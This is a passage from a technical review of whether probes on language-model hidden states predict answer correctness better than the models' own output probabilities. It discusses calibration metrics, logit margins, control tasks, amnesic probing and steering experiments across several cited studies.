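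Random variation raises ECE, especially in small test sets. If a perfectly calibrated predictor has 50 answers in a bin, each with a 50% chance of being right, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is about 0.80 × √(0.25 / 50) = 0.06. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.015 with 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 in ten random subsets of 500.

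Overall ECE can also hide errors that cancel between topics. In the earlier example of two topics with success rates of 90% and 20%, a constant prediction of 0.55 has an overall ECE of 0 but an ECE of 0.35 within each topic. Studies should report AUROC within topics as well as ECE, because a predictor that recognises only the topic can be calibrated within each topic and still have an AUROC of 0.5 there. If the hidden states encode the topic linearly, logistic regression tends to get the average right for each topic in its training data, because its errors are then nearly uncorrelated with topic. This may not hold for topics absent from training, so calibration within topics is most worth checking on those.

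A researcher has to be able to define the groups before grading the answers, because any calibrated predictor looks overconfident on a group selected for being wrong. The Probe-SD paper concludes that the probe misses confident misconceptions, based on its average prediction of 0.67 for questions on which Qwen chose the same wrong option however the options were ordered. A fairer test would take all the questions on which the model chose the same option every time, right or wrong, and compare the probe's average prediction with the model's success rate on them.

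## Comparing the probe with the model's own output probabilities

Researchers fit a probe to graded answers, so a fair comparison requires fitting the model's output probabilities to the same answers. The probe is evidence of uncertainty that the output probabilities don't reveal only if it still predicts correctness better than the fitted probabilities do.

### The logit margin

Suppose a model has to answer YES or NO. The logit margin is the difference between its scores for the two words:

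m = z_YES − z_NO.

If the model can choose only between those words, the probability of YES is sigmoid(m), and the model's preferred answer is YES whenever m is positive. Each logit is the product of the last layer's hidden state h_L, after a final normalisation, and that word's row u of the output matrix. So

m = (u_YES − u_NO) · h_L.

The margin is therefore also a linear probe, but its weights come from the model's own training and it has no fitted constant. A trained probe can use different weights, read an earlier layer and include a constant, so with enough data it should do at least as well as the margin. A small lead is unsurprising, so the size of the lead matters.

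Without the missing constant, a model whose margins separate valid from invalid conclusions can still score at chance. Suppose the margins for three valid conclusions are 5, 6 and 7, and those for three invalid ones are 2, 3 and 4. Every margin is positive, so the model answers YES six times and is right three times. Yet the margin's AUROC is 1, and moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would make all six answers right.

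Overconfidence can have an equally simple cure, since Platt scaling can shrink inflated probabilities as well as move the threshold.

### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* switched to YES-or-NO questions after finding that free-form answers revealed their own correctness. The researchers used 600 logical arguments, with each of 30 proof structures written out in 20 subject areas. They showed the model each argument once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion that a single edit had made invalid, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Logic determines the labels, so no grader has to judge the model's answers. To test the probe on unfamiliar structures, they trained it on 29, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this for every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures.

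Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Its margins still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
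| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

For the smallest model, one threshold, fitted on the other 29 structures each time, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. That is about as much as any threshold could achieve. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold has an accuracy of

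Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

which is 80% for the margin and 90% for the probe. The probe's actual accuracy was 89.8%. So of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe's, the threshold accounts for 31, and only the other 9 required access to the hidden states.

The repair was easy in this design because half the conclusions were valid, so placing the threshold at the median margin worked just as well as fitting it to labels. In ordinary use, nobody knows what share of a model's answers is right. A threshold fitted for one wording of the question also worked less well for others, with accuracy between 63% and 83%.

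Adding worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as fitting a threshold. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The paper infers that the examples mostly moved the threshold. Consistent with this, AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. But the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79, so the examples also reordered many of the conclusions.

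The 8-billion-parameter model used neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses. Limiting it to those two words brought accuracy to 94.3%, and fitting a threshold gave no further improvement. The smallest model's bias towards YES can't have come from preference tuning, since the base version of that model already had the bias.

The probe's lead over the larger models' margins is small but may still be useful. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 conclusions wrong in free-form answers, and the probe classified 63% of those (about 52) correctly. The probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, which implies that it misclassified about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

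### Telling a bad threshold from a missing signal

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with the probe separates three possible causes.

| Cause | Margin's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Signal missed by the output | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| No decodable signal | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

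These are extremes, and Qwen3-0.6B falls between the first two. The last cause depends on the type of probe, since a nonlinear classifier might detect a signal that a linear one misses.

The table leaves out a case in which the margin was reversed. The researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, using "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. Under one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03. No threshold can fix that, but reversing the margin's sign would give 0.97, and a few graded answers would be enough to show that the sign needs reversing.

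Much of the signal in the logic test came from the conclusions alone. When the researchers removed the premises and recomputed the hidden states, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared to 0.962 with the premises. Most of the invalid conclusions were made by adding or removing a negation, which can make a sentence sound implausible whatever the premises are.

The researchers built a second task in which the candidate answer alone does not reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows moves such as "3 units left", and the model judges whether a stated final position is right. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, which the paper treats as no signal. On paths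 of two or three moves, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe.

These short paths are an exception to the paper's main conclusion that the output logits already contain most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge. In the logic test, the smallest model's margin achieved 83% of the probe's improvement over chance. On the short paths it achieved only 43%, so more than half of the decodable signal was missing from the margin.

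Both tasks are synthetic, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The probes also judged statements supplied by the researchers, and those judgments are easier to compare with a YES-or-NO margin than judgments of whether a model's own free-form answer is correct. The paper reports the repair's effect on accuracy but not on calibration. A threshold can sort conclusions well even when the probabilities on either side of it are far too extreme.

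### Right answers that the model never gives

A bad threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found between hidden states and outputs. They measure knowledge separately for each question. Given a set of candidate answers and a way of scoring them,

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal computations gives an average K that is higher, by more than chance would produce, than that of every score based on its output probabilities. K compares the scores of answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

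The study covered about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, and three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the answer key's answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. Their internal score was a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They compared it with three output scores:

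- the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- P(True), the probability that the model chooses "correct" over "incorrect" when asked to judge the answer.

The probe had a higher K than all three scores for every model and kind of fact. Its K averaged 40% higher than the best score's, equivalent to raising K from 0.50 to 0.70. The lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

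P(True) was the best output score throughout. Gekhman and colleagues computed it from the logits of just two options, which makes it a logit margin passed through a sigmoid. The result therefore conflicts directly with the small gaps in the logic test. One possible reason is that they labelled the options "A" and "B", since arbitrary letters reversed the margin in that test. A version with YES and NO might have been a stronger baseline.

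The comparison also favoured the probe because only the probe had training data. Rescaling a single output score can't change K, but a classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions could have combined all three output scores, perhaps with a correction for how common each answer is. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the study tested only three. The study also had no text-only baseline or peer probe, so part of the probe's lead could come from signs of a plausible answer that another model would also detect. Choosing facts that are hard to guess reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

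For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, for 9% of all questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. This is unlikely to be luck, since wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. A preference for high-probability answers can't explain it either, because the model gave these answers very low probabilities.

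A probe with a perfect K can still be poorly calibrated. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked the two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones, for a K of 1, but gave them only a 0.465 and a 0.080 chance of being right. Anyone who relied on those probabilities would have rejected both.

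The practical gain was modest as well. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for picking the most probable answer. The researchers didn't report the same figure for P(True), their strongest output score. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

In open-ended questions, the right answer competes with many others, so correcting one general bias may do little. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual questions on which eight models ranked the wrong first token highest. In 23% to 43% of these failures, depending on the model and the decoding method, decoding the middle layers still scored the right token above the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. A probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%.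 In 67% to 82% of the failures, the model's average output state already favoured the wrong token, a bias linked to how common tokens are. But removing the direction associated with token frequency corrected the first token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of cases.

### What hidden states add to a full set of output features

Even a fitted logit margin uses only part of what the output reveals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline from five groups of features: the answer chosen, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation. The generation signals included token probabilities and agreement across repeated samples. They fitted a logistic regression to each group and a further one to combine the five scores. Then they added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states, and measured

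gain = AUROC(output features + hidden states) − AUROC(output features).

Both models answered cybersecurity questions in two tasks. In the recall task, they named the catalogue identifier for a described weakness or attack technique, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. The last column of the table shows the gain divided by the difference between a perfect score of 1 and the baseline score.

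| Model and task | Output features | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 | 24% |

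All four gains are statistically significant. The probe alone did best on the recall task, where the gain from adding it was smallest. The identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors on that task with an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could appear in the training and test data. Without this baseline, the probe's AUROC of 0.944 would look impressive.

The gains on recall are small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. As a share of that room, they are close to Qwen's gain on multiple choice. Llama's gain on multiple choice was larger partly because the baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation. Llama usually explained its choice, while Qwen usually gave only a letter. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, which is 17% of the remaining room for improvement.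 Leaving out the generation signals made the hidden states seem more valuable, but the combined predictor got worse.

Even the remaining gain may not come from model-side information. The baseline represented text by word and character frequencies, which capture a question's difficulty poorly, and another model's hidden states might have added as much. The gain also depended on the choice of probe. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045, so a poorly chosen probe can also produce a negligible gain.

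AUROC does not measure calibration. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with four confidence measures derived from a model's outputs, before and after Platt scaling. Before scaling, the probes matched or beat the output measures. After scaling, the output measures generally had lower ECE, but the linear probe had a slightly better Brier score than the best output measure (0.184 against 0.187). Most of the probes' apparent advantage in calibration therefore disappeared once the output measures had also been fitted to labels.

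How much a probe's signal overlaps with the model's output confidence varies by model. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Controlling for the model's highest output probability and the size of its hidden state removed 60% of the probe's correlation with loss, on average across 14 models. The remaining signal was clear in Llama's 1-billion-parameter model but negligible in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter ones. Token loss is computed directly from the output probabilities, so some overlap is inevitable. Token loss is also a poor stand-in for correctness. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain in Li's study, even though little of its signal remained in Carmichael's.

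A probe can also beat the output signals by a wide margin at detecting something other than correctness. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes detected the altered contexts with an AUROC above 0.98, while no reported measure of output uncertainty exceeded 0.70. Those measures reflect the model's uncertainty about its next words, so a fairer baseline would have been to ask the model whether the earlier step was right and use the margin between YES and NO. Among the altered problems, the same probes were near chance at predicting which ones the model would get wrong.

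## Asking what the signal stands for and whether the model uses it

A probe that predicts correctness better than the model's fitted output probabilities shows that correctness is decodable from the hidden states. Retained calibration also requires the model to represent an estimate of its own chance of being right, and anyone who hopes to elicit that estimate assumes that the rest of the model can use it. Suppose a pupil's handwriting gets untidy on the questions she gets wrong. An examiner could use the untidiness to predict her mistakes, but it isn't her estimate of how well she is doing, and she doesn't use it to decide whether to guess. A correctness probe may similarly detect a signal that predicts errors but isn't the model's estimate of its own correctness and isn't used by the rest of the model.

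If a signal represents the model's chance of being right, it should track that chance even when cues that usually accompany correct answers, such as a familiar name, point the other way. If the model uses the signal, changing it should change the model's behavior, such as its stated confidence or whether it refuses.

### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned in training rather than from the hidden states. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired each real task with a made-up one. In their main example, the probe used hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tag 7. These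 tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
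| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large network could have done so mostly by memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

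The method has to change for correctness probes because words recur between the training and test data, but questions usually don't. If a researcher shuffles the right and wrong labels across all questions, any probe will score about 0.5 on held-out questions, however much it memorised, so every probe will look selective. The researcher has to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the kind of fact a question asks about. For example, the researcher might toss a coin for each kind and label every question about birthplaces "right" and every question about employers "wrong". A probe that learns these labels could also have memorised the model's success rate for each kind of fact, which is the shortcut that made ParaRel easy to predict.

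*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so position alone is a useful predictor. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect much more than position. Shuffling labels within each topic would similarly test whether a correctness probe detects more than topic.

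High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe has just memorised its labels, but it doesn't identify the property that the probe detects. If the hidden states encode how familiar each name is, a probe that predicts correctness from that familiarity will do far better on the real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property, which goes too far when that property is correctness.

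Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that hidden states record which word the model is reading, so success on a control task isn't due to the probe alone.

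### Information the model doesn't need

A probe can decode a property even if that property never helped the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help. Yet probes on the networks' sentence vectors could tell past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes were about as accurate on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

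Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance. They also trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less information about the "c".

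These networks are tiny by current standards. A large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so its hidden states give a correctness probe even more incidental information about names, topics and style, much of which happens to correlate with success. Kazei distinguishes refusal from correctness. Refusing is the model's own decision, so some hidden state must encode it before the refusal begins. Correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, and a model can produce all its answers without representing that relation.

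### Recall strength and truth

Correctness probes may detect the strength of the model's recall. A model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly say that he was born there. The same link gives the right answer to a question about where his political career began. If a probe detects the strength of this link, it will score both answers highly.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea by dividing a model's errors into two kinds. They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer they then blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token's hidden state draws on earlier tokens, from the subject's name. They compared the model's next-token probabilities with the block (Q) and without it (P) by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

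JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

This measure is 0 if blocking the subject's name changes nothing. Cheang and colleagues set a threshold at the measure's average value for right answers. They call the 1,406 wrong answers above the threshold "associated" errors, which depend heavily on what the model links with the subject. The other 7,381 are "unassociated" errors, such as naming a plausible city for somebody the model knows nothing about.

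The hidden states for associated errors resembled those for correct recall. The subject's hidden states were about as large for associated errors as for right answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between states at the end of the prompt was about 0.2 among right answers and among associated errors, presumably because information about each subject had moved the states apart. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The table gives AUROC for telling right answers from each kind of error.

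| Predictor | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A signal of recall strength would therefore fail on the errors that matter most to the retained-calibration claim. A strong link concentrates the output probability on a few tokens, so associated errors tend to be confident ones. Suppose recall were equally strong for all of LLaMA's right answers and associated errors. A probe that detected only recall would give all 4,912 of them the same probability, and after fitting that probability would be 0.71, because 3,506 are right. The probe would be calibrated, yet it couldn't separate any of these errors from the right answers. Its overall AUROC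 would hide the problem. If it scored 0.93 against unassociated errors, which are 84% of the total, and 0.5 against associated ones, its AUROC on all errors would be

0.84 · 0.93 + 0.16 · 0.5 = 0.86.

The mix of errors also depends on how popular the subject is. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. A recall signal will therefore look better on a test set full of obscure names than on the subjects people usually ask about.

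Fine-tuning had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously got right. Training on associated errors instead brought the refusal rate for questions that had produced such errors to only 33%.

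Associated errors resemble right answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted them. They classed wrong answers as associated errors if they depended on the subject more than the average right answer did, but applied no such threshold to the right answers. They point out that later interventions on the hidden states of the subject and the last token showed the same pattern without using attention. These checks are not fully independent, since attention carries information from the subject to the last token. Comparing associated errors only with right answers above the same threshold would be fairer.

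The probe's AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is also well above chance, while the answer's probability is useless there. The probe could be detecting information about truth that is missing from the output. It could also be detecting the kind of fact, because each kind had its own prompt template and strong links may mislead the model more often about, for example, birthplaces than native languages. A text-only baseline given just the template would help to decide between these explanations.

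In Ashuach's study, own probes did slightly better than peer probes on factual questions where two models differed, which is evidence that at least some of the signal is specific to the model. The fame of the subject can't explain this lead, since both models read the same name. Recall strength can explain it, because one model may have stored a link that the other did not. The lead also emerged only after the early layers, when recall would be under way. It therefore doesn't show that the probes detect truth. Repeating the comparison on only right answers and associated errors would test whether they do.

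Recall alone is a poorer explanation for Gekhman's finding that a probe can rank a right answer first even when the model never generates it. How strongly a name triggers recall is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't rank them. The strength of the link between the name and each candidate answer could rank them, but then the wrong answers that the model kept giving should have ranked first. Some hidden states seem to hold more than recall strength, at least once the candidate answer is in the text.

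Recall strength could still be one input to an estimate of the model's chance of being right. Such an estimate would also have to reflect other sources of doubt, so that a half-remembered date and a difficult sum got the same score if the model was equally likely to get them right. Most probes fail to transfer from trivia to word problems, which suggests that they detect only an input to the estimate.

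### Removing a property from the hidden states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model relies on a property, deleting it from the hidden states should change the output. Their method deletes it one direction at a time:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weights w that predicts the property from the hidden state h.
2. Remove that direction, replacing h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.
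3. Fit a new classifier to what is left, and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited states to the rest of the model and measure the change in its output.

Any damage to the hidden states can hurt performance, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context. Its accuracy was 94% before they removed anything.

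| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet BERT predicted words just as well after they removed that information. Removing parts of speech harmed its predictions far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions leaves little, whichever ones they are. When the researchers gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy returned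 to normal for most properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing those relations had destroyed other information too.

The result for phrases depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in this version of the test. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Deleting the information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word.

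A correctness study that uses this method should measure the model's stated confidence, its refusal rate and its logit margin on a question such as whether the answer is right, as well as the answers themselves. A model might use an uncertainty estimate only to decide how strongly to hedge or whether to refuse, and erasing the estimate would then leave its answers unchanged.

Erasure can produce both false positives and false negatives. The output may change only because erasure also deleted something that correlates with the property. The output may also stay the same even though the model uses the property, since erasure removes only what a linear classifier can find. The model may go on using a nonlinear copy, or later layers may rebuild the property from the states of other tokens.

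Ying and colleagues used a refined form of erasure called LEACE, which makes the smallest change that gives true and false statements the same average hidden state, so that a linear probe can't tell them apart. After they erased one type of truth, such as truth in fiction, new probes fell to chance on that type but still worked perfectly when trained and tested on another. This adds to their evidence for domain-specific directions, but it doesn't show whether the model uses any of them, because the experiment measured the probes' accuracy and not the model's answers.

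### Steering along a direction

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) points out that amnesic methods only remove information, and changes the encoded value instead. Steering is the simplest intervention of this kind. It adds a multiple of some direction d to the hidden state while the model runs,

h ← h + α·d,

where α sets the size of the push. If d is the probe's weight vector, the result can mislead. Suppose a hidden state has two activations,

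h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n,

where c is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and n is unrelated variation, such as the topic. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂ = c and is always right. If the rest of the model reads only h₂, its output doesn't depend on c at all, yet pushing along (1, −1) changes it. If the rest of the model reads h₁ + h₂, its output does depend on c, yet the same push leaves that sum unchanged. So steering along a probe's weights can succeed when the model ignores the signal and fail when the model uses it.

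Pushing along the average difference between right and wrong answers, here (2, 0), would give the correct verdict both times. In real data, though, that difference includes everything else that distinguishes the two groups. Kazei found that the difference between the average states of refusals and wrong answers also contained information about topics and dates.

Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with the domain-specific and general truth directions they had found. The test used 1,024 factual questions, each with its right answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, borrowed from another question. They added each direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

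log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻).

The domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93, and Ying and colleagues say that the interventions adjusted the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. One reason they suggest for the general direction's harmful effect is that it also carries variation related to flattering the user, which has no bearing on a factual test. The direction specific to flattery did even more harm.

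Even the positive result may not mean that the model uses a truth signal. The domain-specific directions had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, and the largest effect, about 0.10, where it strongly preferred the right one. The model preferred the right answer about nine times out of ten because the wrong answers came from other questions. An intervention that only strengthened existing preferences would produce the same pattern. It would also raise the model's confidence in its own errors, which would show up in a test on questions where the model prefers a wrong answer it generated itself.

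Kazei's experiments with refusals had much larger effects. He pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state once, at the last token of the prompt, along a direction that separates upcoming refusals from wrong answers. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind. Push sizes are relative to the average size of the hidden state, and a minus sign means a push away from refusal.

| Original reply | Outcome | −1.2 | No push | +0.9 |
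|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| | Ends as a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Ends as a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| | Stays right | 93% | 100% | 57% |

After a push towards refusal, nearly all the wrong answers began with refusal wording, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff", but most still went on to give an answer. Starting the reply with those words, without changing the hidden state, produced about the same share of full refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly. Pushes of the same size in random directions had no such effect unless they were larger than the hidden state itself. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins,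 not whether the model has the fact, though the push towards refusal did spoil some right answers.

The best direction for prediction was not the best for steering. A probe that Kazei fitted to the hidden states before their final normalisation separated refusals from wrong answers just as well as the one in the table, but steering with it had half the effect. Three directions between 50 and 81 degrees apart all produced the same change in behaviour, so producing that change doesn't identify a direction as the model's own refusal signal.

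Kazei found no comparable control when he pushed along a correctness direction. Pushes towards and away from "correct" had similar effects, and the few answers that changed mostly came from the same borderline questions. One would expect this even if the direction encoded the chance of being right, because raising an estimate of success doesn't supply a missing fact. A better test would have measured whether the push changed the model's expressed confidence.

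In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), the output did match the signal. The probe reads Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states over a mathematics problem and predicts the logarithm of the number of tokens the model will write while reasoning about it. A preregistered test on 60 problems shifted the hidden states at layer 15 by two standard deviations along the probe's direction. The probe's readings in later layers moved by about 0.19, roughly a 20% change in predicted length if the logarithms are natural, but the model's actual reasoning length did not change.

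The failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores its estimate of difficulty. Ishraq and colleagues tried one direction at one layer with one size of push, and their analysis suggests that the probe draws on 20 to 50 dimensions. If the model averaged 20 copies of a signal, pushing one copy would have a twentieth of the full effect. The model may also use the signal at another layer, or only after it starts reasoning. Ishraq and colleagues note that Sheng and colleagues found a different direction that did change reasoning length. A failed intervention rules out an effect only for the layer, push size and direction tested, so researchers who report one should state how large an effect they could have detected and repeat the test with several of each.

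### Predicting correctness from features the model uses

If a feature merely accompanies success in the training data, a change of data can break the connection. A feature that helps to produce the answer should be a more dependable predictor. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this with Llama 3 8B on five tasks. In one, the model says whether a price lies between two bounds. A simple algorithm for this compares the price with each bound and combines the results. To find where the model stores such an intermediate result, they searched for a part of the hidden state that they could swap between two prompts,

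h_new = (I − P) h_base + P h_source,

where P keeps only that part and I − P keeps the rest. They chose P so that the model's answer after the swap was the one the algorithm would give. Unlike a push of arbitrary size, a swap inserts a value that the model produced itself.

They then used these causal features to predict correctness on altered prompts. In their main method, counterfactual simulation, they took the relevant part of the hidden state from a new prompt and inserted it into prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the algorithm predicts, they predicted that the model had answered the new prompt correctly. The table gives AUROC for five of the ten tests. The third column is for an ordinary correctness probe at the last prompt token, and the fourth is for the same kind of probe on the causal feature.

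| Task and alteration | Output confidence, best version | Probe, last token | Probe, causal feature | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Who received an object, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
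| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

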